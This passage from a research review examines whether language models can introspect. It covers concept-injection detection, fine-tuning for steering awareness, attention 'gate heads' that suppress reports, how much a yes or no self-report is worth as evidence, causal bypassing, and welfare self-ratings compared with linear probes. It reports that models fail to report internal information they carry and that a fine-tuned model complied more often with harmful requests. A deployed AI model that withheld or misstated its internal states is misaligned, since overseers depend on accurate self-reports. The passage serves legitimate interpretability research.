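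Training the model's parameters can have a larger effect, but the effect is harder to interpret. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report injections of 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. After training, the general-purpose Qwen2.5 32B detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9%, and named the right concept in 71.2% of them. None of the trained models reported an injection in runs without one. Results for the other models varied widely, and Llama 3 8B reached only 43.3%. Ferrara's fine-tuned model, described earlier, showed a similar increase.

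Singh and colleagues point out that fine-tuning may create a mechanism for one particular task rather than reveal an existing ability, so it shows what a model can learn but not what it could do before. Some of Rivera and Africa's own results support this objection. When they tested a trained Gemma 2 9B on steering vectors calculated by other methods, it detected 64–96% of the vectors that pointed in roughly the same direction as those from training, but only 1–9% of those that didn't. The model had learned to recognise a certain family of directions, which is a much narrower ability than noticing any interference.

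Rivera and Africa's analysis of the same model also shows what existed before the training. They subtracted the activations in runs without an injection from those in runs with one, and tracked the difference through the layers. The differences for various concepts gradually turned towards a common direction. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point exactly the same way, rose from about 0.2 at the injection to 0.75 at the end. A single linear formula, fitted to the training concepts, predicted the final difference for new concepts. When they added the predicted difference directly at the last layer, the model was as likely to report an injection as it was after a normal injection.

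The original model transformed injected vectors about as predictably, but towards a different direction, and that direction did not trigger a report in the trained model. Rivera and Africa conclude that training redirected an existing process, teaching the model to read out information that already reached the last layer.

The training also lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on a test of school mathematics from 82.8% to 13.0%. Even without steering, Qwen2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after the training, up from 1%. Detecting steering did not help the models resist it. When Rivera and Africa steered them towards wrong answers to factual questions, all five models they tested gave those answers more often than before the training.

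Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, trained small Llama models to say which of ten sentences contained an injection. The 1-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 9.6%, slightly below chance, to 60.6%. Before training, it had reached only 15.4% even at the best combination of layer and strength. Its answers therefore provide little evidence of the latent capacity that the researchers say training unlocked, although probes might have found unused information. The 8-billion-parameter model could already locate every injection at its best setting before training, so training extended an existing ability, raising its average over all settings from 16.8% to 28.3%.

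Hahami and colleagues also report that the smallest model improved at choosing the stronger of two injections, a task it wasn't trained on. Its average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%. Since guessing gives 50%, the average doesn't show that the model learned the new task, although its accuracy reached 100% at some settings.

Whether training reveals or creates an ability therefore depends on what "ability" means. The bias vector and the analysis of Gemma 2 suggest that the activations contained usable information about injections before training. The model may still have learned during training to use that information to answer questions about injections. A high score after training doesn't show that something had been suppressing such answers.

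### Gate heads and router heads

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) searched attention heads for the source of the default "no". They gave three smaller models a list of ten words, either altered the activations at one word or left all ten unchanged, and asked for the number of the altered word, or "none" if there wasn't one. They repeated the test with letters and number words as labels, and with the labels in random order. They took the permitted label with the highest logit as the answer, so they didn't need a grading model.

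In each model, an automatic search selected 32 "gate heads", or 3–4% of all heads. Resetting these heads' outputs to their values from a run without an injection made the models answer "none" much more often. In the opposite experiment, Zou and colleagues copied the heads' outputs from a run with an injection into a run without one. In Gemma 3 12B, this raised the share of answers that named a position from 12% to 63%.

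One or two "router heads" in a later layer help determine which position the model names. When the gate heads' outputs came from an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs came from an injection at another, the models named the router heads' position in 38–40% of runs and the gate heads' position in 3–5%.

The next experiment separated whether a model has the location from whether it reports it. Zou and colleagues reset the gate heads and also supplied the router heads with a location from an injected run. The table shows how often the models answered "none".

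| | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected run, unchanged | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| Gate heads reset | 81.5% | 60.7% | 80.7% |
| Gate heads reset, location supplied | 76.3% | 53.9% | 73.7% |
| No injection | 89.4% | 62.8% | 87.8% |

Supplying the location reduced the "none" answers by only 5 to 7 percentage points. A model can therefore have the location in the heads that normally help it choose a position and still answer that nothing was injected. These percentages don't show whether the supplied position scored higher than the other nine. If it did, the location had reached the logits, but "none" scored higher.

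The concepts came from a pool of 300 that the models located most accurately, so typical concepts would probably give weaker results. Random directions of the same size did not increase reports of a position. This fits the finding that random vectors hardly affected Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and it suggests that the heads respond only to certain directions.

Both studies use the word "gate", but the components behave differently.

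| | Macar and colleagues | Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Type of gate | Features in feed-forward blocks | Attention heads |
| Position in the network | From 73% of the way through to the last layer | 41–64% of the way through |
| Effect of an injection on the gates | They become less active and stop favouring "no" | Their outputs change and favour a report |
| Effect of resetting the gates in injected runs | Detection falls from 39.5% to 10.1% | "None" rises by 35–57 points |
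| Other type of block | Attention has little effect | Feed-forward blocks not studied |

The gate heads act roughly like the evidence carriers, passing on evidence that makes a report more likely. They could belong to an earlier stage of the same process, with feed-forward gates later on, but nobody has looked for both in one model. Attention matters more in Zou and colleagues' task, possibly because they altered a single earlier word, so attention had to carry the signal to the last position. Macar and colleagues found many evidence carriers at the last position immediately after the injection, which suggests the signal didn't have to travel far.

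The two methods also have different weaknesses. Transcoders only approximate a block, as Zou and colleagues point out, so their features may not exactly match the model's computation. The search for gate heads covered only a limited range of middle layers, so it couldn't have found similar heads near the output. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), which studies a different introspection task, also reports heads that attend to the altered position when an injection raises or lowers a neuron's activity.

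### Whether this explains the Qwen result

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues call the circuit in Gemma a plausible counterpart to the late drop in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. No one has tested whether the same kind of features cause the drop, and the gate heads that Zou and colleagues found are also untested in the Qwen model.

The locations only partly match. Layer 45 of Gemma, which has the strongest effect on detection, corresponds to about layer 46 in the Qwen model, where "yes" begins to appear under the logit lens, long before it falls. Some of Gemma's gates are in its last few layers, where "yes" falls in Qwen, but their separate contribution is unknown.

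Gates of this kind should also widen the gap in logits between injected and untouched runs. Suppose they lower the difference between the logits of "yes" and "no" by 10 without an injection and by 7 with one. "Yes" would then fall in both runs, as it does in Qwen, but the gap between the runs would grow by 3 logits. If the gap in Qwen shrinks in logits as well as in probabilities, gates like those in Gemma can't be the main cause. Normalisation or a component that specifically weakens a strong "yes" would then be more likely.

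The Qwen experiment is closer to Zou and colleagues' task in that steering ends before the question, so attention has to retrieve the signal from earlier positions. In Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 12B, the last-layer activations still clearly separated the ten possible injection locations, while in Llama 3.1 8B the activations for different locations partly overlapped. The last layers therefore don't always remove such information, even in models that often fail to report it.

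Learned denial could also help explain why Qwen's answers depend so much on the prompt. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that asking about manipulated activations may trigger a denial that only a convincing document can overcome, while asking vaguely what seems salient may not. They also suggest that the model may instead find it easier to represent what is salient now than what someone did to its activations. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

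## What a self-report shows about an internal state

A person who sees only a model's answer has to infer the model's internal state from it. For injected concepts, this takes a short calculation, because researchers have measured how often models answer "yes" with and without an injection. Nobody has such measurements for most other internal states.

### From an answer to a probability

The value of an answer depends on the false positive rate and the hit rate, which is how often the model says "yes" when there was an injection. They change the odds of an injection as follows:

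odds after "yes" = odds before × hit rate / false positive rate

odds after "no" = odds before × (1 − hit rate) / (1 − false positive rate)

Suppose an experimenter injects a concept in half of all runs. With the short default prompt, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B outputs "yes" in 0.3% of runs with an injection and 0.2% of runs without one. A "no" therefore changes the odds of an injection from 1 to 0.997/0.998, a probability of 49.97%. It is almost useless as evidence, because the model outputs "no" in nearly every run of either kind.

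The table repeats this arithmetic with other averages from Pearson-Vogel et al. and Macar et al. The last two columns are calculated from those averages, not measured, and every calculation starts from even odds.

| Model and condition | Hit rate | False positive rate | Probability of an injection after "yes" | Probability of an injection after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, default | 0.3% | 0.2% | 60% | 49.97% |
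| The same with the document on introspection | 39.9% | 0.8% | 98% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 27B, default | 10.8% | 0% | 100%, if false positives never occur | 47% |
| The same without the refusal direction | 63.8% | 7.3% | 90% | 28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with the document | about 73% | 97% | 43% | 90% |

With the document, a "yes" from the Qwen model is strong evidence of an injection, but a "no" still leaves a probability of more than one in three that an injection occurred. This asymmetry is typical of a model that rarely says "yes". Even with no false positives, the hit rate would have to be about 95% or higher for a "no" to bring that probability below 5%.

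In the two Gemma rows, removing the refusal direction makes a "no" more informative but a "yes" slightly less so. The 100% for a "yes" in the default row depends on a count of zero false positives. If the true false-positive rate were 0.5%, that figure would be 96%.

With the document, Llama says "yes" more often when there is no injection than when there is one, so a "no" is better evidence of an injection than a "yes".

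These figures depend on how often the experimenter alters a run. If only one run in a thousand were altered, a "yes" from Qwen with the document would raise the probability that the run was altered from 0.1% to about 5%. The figures also average over concepts that models report at very different rates. In the earlier experiment at higher steering strength, Gemma reported every injection of "garlic" and none of "silk", so its "no" was good evidence against an injection of "garlic" but no evidence against one of "silk".

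Even within a single model, the hit rate depends on how the prompt is worded. Macar and colleagues tried seven versions of their question on Gemma and the larger Qwen3-235B. Three versions, including one that told the model to be sceptical, gave moderate detection and no false positives. Asking only whether the model noticed anything unusual, or describing injections as strong associations, led to more false positives and fewer hits. Requiring a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma but not in Qwen. When the researchers turned the exchange into a story about an AI, Gemma reported injections that had not happened.

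A model may also answer "no" because it assigns the concept to the wrong source. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), researchers injected concepts while a model processed a picture, and replaced the picture's internal states with those of a plain grey image. When they made the replacement by layer 15, the model reported injections properly. When they made it later, the model still failed to report them, but it often described the injected concept as visible in the picture. Someone who asked only about injected thoughts would have recorded a failure, although the concept had reached the output.

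### States that nobody planted

Researchers could calculate all of these rates only because they chose which runs to alter. To measure how reliable a model is when it writes that it is content, or that it has no goals of its own, they would need some runs in which the statement was true and others in which it was false. Nobody has a way to sort runs like this without relying on the model's own report, and there is no agreement on what a model would need in order to have feelings.

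Detection rates for injected states are a poor guide to how often a model would notice states that arise without injection. An injection is an abrupt disturbance, and Macar and colleagues describe detection as recognising whether the internal state fits the rest of the context. A goal built in by training, or a mood that suits the conversation, would fit the context. A model that notices most injections could therefore miss every such state. Lindsey also warns that injection puts models in an unnatural setting, and that it is unclear how the results translate to ordinary conditions.

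A model's default answers about feelings are also likely to differ from its default answers about injected thoughts, because training data contain far more talk of pain, wishes and moods. Perez and Long (2023) point out in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* that the people who rate answers may also reward or penalise what a model says about such states. If a model claims to be happy whatever its state, its hit rate and false positive rate are both 100%, so the claim doesn't change the odds that it is happy. Denials from a model trained to deny all feelings are equally uninformative, because both rates are 0%.

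### True answers that are not introspective

Even a correct "yes" may not come from introspection. The first section introduced three of Lindsey's criteria for introspection: accuracy, grounding and internality (the state influences the report inside the model, not through text the model has already written). His fourth criterion is metacognitive representation, which means that the model represents that it is in a state before or while reporting that state.

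The last condition excludes answers that a model gives without first registering its own state. Suppose an experimenter stimulates the internal features that make a model say "love" and then asks what it is thinking about. The model begins with the standard opening "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes the next word "love". The answer is accurate, grounded and internal, but the model registered nothing about its state before the word appeared.

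Lindsey did not find representations of the model's own states directly, but he argues that its answer to a yes-or-no question is indirect evidence for them. An urge to say "love" can't by itself produce a "yes", so the model has to work out something about the urge, if only that it is out of place. Singh and colleagues reply that a simple rule could also produce the "yes". A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a vector's size passed a threshold would detect many injections without representing its own states as such.

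Zou and colleagues apply the four criteria to their test with ten words. They argue that their gate heads support a metacognitive interpretation, because the model processes the information and regulates whether to express it before answering. This makes a direct translation from state to word less likely. But a threshold followed by a switch would also process information and regulate its expression, so it is still unclear whether the fourth criterion is met.

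#### A thin and a thick definition

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) use a less demanding definition of introspection. They call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links the report to what it describes. They don't require the model's access to be direct or private.

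Even this minimal definition excludes some self-reports. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a poem about elephants and describe how it wrote it. The model listed six steps, including reading the poem aloud several times, which it can't do. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that the description is most plausibly an imitation of what human writers say about their work.

Comșa and Shanahan's positive example concerns temperature, a setting that makes the sampling of words more or less random. When they asked an older Gemini model for its temperature, it usually denied having one. When they set the temperature low and told the model that it had one, it correctly estimated "relatively low", citing the consistency of its recent responses. At a high temperature, it did not answer the same question accurately. They count the correct estimate as minimal introspection because the temperature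 affected the text, which in turn affected the estimate. The estimate fails Lindsey's internality criterion because this influence passed through the text.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that a person can correctly report whether they have a fever without introspecting, for example if an experimenter took their temperature while they slept and showed them the thermometer when they woke up. They therefore propose a thicker definition, under which introspection must yield information about internal states more reliably than any process that is available to a third party and uses the same amount of computation or less. Philosophers call this advantage privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates it with hunger, which people can usually recognise in themselves without observing their own behaviour.

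Song and colleagues tested whether models can judge their own temperature better than other models can. They asked four GPT and Gemini models, at temperatures from 0 to 2, to write a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence and then say whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, regardless of the actual temperature. In a second experiment, models judged the temperature used for their own sentences and for those of other models. They did no better than chance in either case, and were no more accurate about their own sentences.

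The thin definition is too easy to satisfy if an outside observer could do as well from the same text. But temperature is an unfavourable test for privileged access, because software applies it to the scores after the last layer, so the network never contains the setting. The only evidence available only to the model would be how improbable it had rated each sampled word, and the models showed no sign of using that.

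Injected concepts are a fairer test because the text in the Qwen experiment is identical with and without an injection, so someone who reads only the conversation has to guess. With the document, the model does better than guessing, and in this sense it has privileged access. The advantage disappears if the reader can also see the activations. In Ferrara's study, a linear probe detected changes almost perfectly while the models' own answers were at chance. Such a probe takes very little computation to run, although training it requires labelled examples.

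Pearson-Vogel and colleagues adopt elements of both definitions and claim only "intervention reporting". Other evidence on privileged access is mixed, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Binder and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained to predict the first model's behaviour. In another study, however, models' judgments about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own word probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

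### Causal bypassing

Injection experiments seem to establish grounding, since the researchers change the state and the report changes too. Morris and Plunkett, in the forum post *tests of llm introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, explain why this is not enough. The experimenter wants to show the path

intervention → internal state → report

but the intervention may also affect the report by a path that avoids the state:

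intervention → report

If the second path alone produces the report, the report is accurate but doesn't depend on the state it describes. This is called causal bypassing.

For example, fine-tuning a model to take risks may also teach it the sentence "I am risk-seeking" as a separate fact. The model would then still repeat the sentence if it later became cautious. Similarly, a vector for "bread" may make a model say it is thinking about bread simply because the vector makes it talk about bread.

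Morris and Plunkett originally thought that asking a model whether an injection took place avoids the problem of bypassing. A vector for text in capitals is unrelated to the idea of being injected, so they saw no direct way for it to produce a "yes". On this view, detecting an injection is stronger evidence of grounding than identifying what was injected. They later added a note that even detection might not avoid bypassing.

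In Llama 3.1 8B, injecting a vector pushed the answers to control questions about facts towards "yes" by the same amount as the answer to the question about the injection. A vector can therefore produce a correct "yes" without any connection to the idea of being injected. The controls for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B make this explanation less likely for that model, but they don't show that the model represents the trace of an injection as an injection.

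### Ratings that follow the question

Asking about a state can also change it. Researchers evaluating model welfare sometimes ask a model to rate its own state with a number. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) compared such ratings with linear probes in eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of 1 to 27 billion parameters.

The researchers studied wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. For each, they built a probe from the difference between responses that a model wrote under opposite instructions, such as to be happy or to be sad. They then generated 100 ten-turn conversations per model, with another model playing the user. After each turn, they asked the model for a rating from 0 to 9, such as how happy it was, and removed the question before the conversation continued. The rating they used was the average of the ten digits, weighted by the model's probability for each, so it could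 show shifts that a single sampled digit would miss.

Over the ten turns, the ratings for wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the probe readings taken before the question fell. The table shows how closely the ratings and readings were related within turns.

| | Probe before the question | Probe after the question |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations of model and state with a significant positive association (of 32) | 13 | 19 |
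| Average share of the rating's variance that the probe explains in those combinations | 2.0% | 13.6% |

This difference could have come from where the readings were taken, since the first probe reading is an average over a whole response and the second comes from a single token. Martorell and Bianchi therefore took another reading at the same kind of token after the user's real next message. That reading was no more closely related to the rating than the reading before the question.

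The rating question moved the probe's output a median of 3.1 standard deviations from that reading. A question about the length of the last response moved it just as far, so the shift doesn't depend on asking about feelings. Every question asked only for a number, and this format may account for part of the shift. If so, it would be misleading to say that the question had changed the model's mood.

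The ratings depend partly on internal information. When Martorell and Bianchi steered the models along a probe's direction, the rating moved the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations. But the rating was most closely related to its own state's probe in only 9 combinations, and picking one of the four probes at random would give 8 on average. By a finer measure, the ratings were slightly more closely related to their own state's probe than to the others. The ratings a model gave itself also resembled those it gave the user. Larger models were no better at rating the specific state that existed before the question.

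The probes may measure the emotion that a text expresses rather than a state of the model. After the question, they may also pick up the number the model is about to write, because they read the same calculation that produces it. Even the 13.6% could therefore overstate what the rating reveals. The models were compressed and could not reason before answering, so ratings might be more informative in other settings. In these tests, though, the rating was almost unrelated to the emotion in the model's preceding response, which makes it a poor measure of that emotion.

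### The human parallel

People's reports about themselves have similar weaknesses. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people who explain their own behaviour often don't observe what caused it. They judge which cause would be plausible, so they are right when the real cause happens to be plausible. Their explanation can then be accurate without introspection, just as a model can correctly call itself a transformer because it has learned to say so.

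In one experiment, people received painful electric shocks during a learning task and then agreed to repeat it. Those given only a weak reason for continuing had smaller bodily reactions the second time and learned better than those given a good reason, but they did not rate the shocks as significantly less painful. The bodily measurements showed a difference that was missing from the reports, much as a probe can detect information inside a model that is missing from its output.

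Nisbett and Wilson also distinguish knowing one's present attitude from knowing that it has changed. In a study by Bem and McConnell, people wrote an essay against their own opinion and moved towards the essay's position. They could state their new opinion, but believed they had already held it a week earlier. The prompts in the Qwen experiment differ in a similar way, since the vague one is about a present state and the accurate one is about a change.

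The parallel has limits. Nisbett and Wilson studied the processes behind judgments and choices, so their evidence doesn't show that people are wrong when they say they are in pain. Their conclusion was also disputed. Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, treats their disagreement with Ericsson and Simon over verbal reports as typical of the polarised positions on introspection. Similar errors can also have different causes in people and models. A comment on Morris and Plunkett's post suggests that people, too, fill in their inner states from theory, but people aren't trained on millions of ranked answers about what they should say of themselves. Researchers can also set a particular internal state in a model and then ask the model about it, which Ferrara notes is impossible with human participants.

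### How far to trust self-reports

Some researchers conclude that self-reports understate what is inside a model. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues argue that safety tests based only on sampled answers could miss a model's abilities, and that plans relying on models to describe themselves could miss information the models carry. The strong "yes" signal before the last layers of the Qwen model and Gemma's improvement with a trained bias vector both support this. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, a direction that favours "yes" similarly restored correct reports under one prompt, but under another it produced more reports of an injection without making the model better at naming the concept.

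Others doubt that models' statements about themselves report inner states at all. In 2023, Perez and Long wrote that these statements are spurious as self-reports because they reflect human texts, rewards from human raters and explicit instructions. The elephant poem fits this description. The injection experiments are an exception, because imitation can't explain why a model answers the same text differently after a change to its activations. But these experiments test only a narrow question, and a model that answers it well may still invent the rest of its report. Lindsey points out that even in successful trials, the model may be embellishing when it adds details such as a thought feeling "overly intense".

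Perez and Long think self-reports could become useful. They propose training models on many questions about themselves that have known answers, then testing whether the ability carries over to kinds of questions not used in training. If it does, the models' answers about pain or desires might deserve some weight. They would also check whether a model answers related questions consistently, whether similar models agree, whether its answers withstand contrary evidence, and whether plausible internal states help cause them.

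They are not confident that this will work. The training could change the very states it is supposed to reveal, and no self-report would persuade someone who believes that only living organisms can be conscious. Later experiments give mixed support. Qwen3-32B learned to describe its trained preferences accurately without any training on descriptions. In Rivera and Africa's study, a model that had learned to report injected vectors recognised those similar to its training examples but missed most others. To report feelings after training on injected vectors, a model would have to generalise much further.

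These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different reports. A model can understate an injection when it answers "no" and overstate its inner life when it describes writing a poem. Neither case is a reason to give all of models' self-reports less or more weight.

Finding a signal inside the model that doesn't appear in its answer also doesn't show that the model holds a belief, because a trace that a probe can decode may play no part in anything else the model does. Calling it concealment implies that something in the model withholds the information for a purpose, but a constant push towards "no" would produce the same denial. No experiment described here tests whether the model has experiences. Lindsey explicitly leaves that question open, as do Martorell and Bianchi.

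### A procedure for reading a report

The following steps apply to any self-report that researchers want to use as evidence.

1. **Run trials with a known truth.** Create the state in some runs and not in others, keep the text the same, and count hits and false positives separately. Include a model that can demonstrably make the report, as Ferrara did, to make sure that a failure doesn't come from the test itself.
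2. **Use several wordings.** Ask neutrally, sceptically and with the meaning of "yes" reversed. Ask the same question about something else, such as another model or the user. If the answers hardly differ, they are not specifically about the model's own state.
3. **Read the logits as well as the samples.** Sampling the same prompt again adds little. If the default Qwen rates applied exactly to every run, 1,000 denials in a row would lower the probability of an injection only from 50% to 27%. A single reading of the probabilities would show whether "yes" stands at 0.3% or 0.2%.
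4. **Compare the report with an internal measurement.** Take it before the question and again afterwards, and test the probe on examples it has not seen. Check that the report is more closely related to this state than to others. To show that the state affects the report, change the state and see whether the report follows.
5. **Draw separate conclusions for "yes" and "no".** For a "yes", the false positive rate matters most, together with any path that bypasses the state. For a "no", it is the hit rate. Both conclusions hold only for the prompts, the states and the model in the trials.

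If nobody can create or verify a state independently, the first step is impossible and the two rates remain unknown. Consistent wording, logits and internal measurements can still show what the answer depends on, but not how likely it is to be true.
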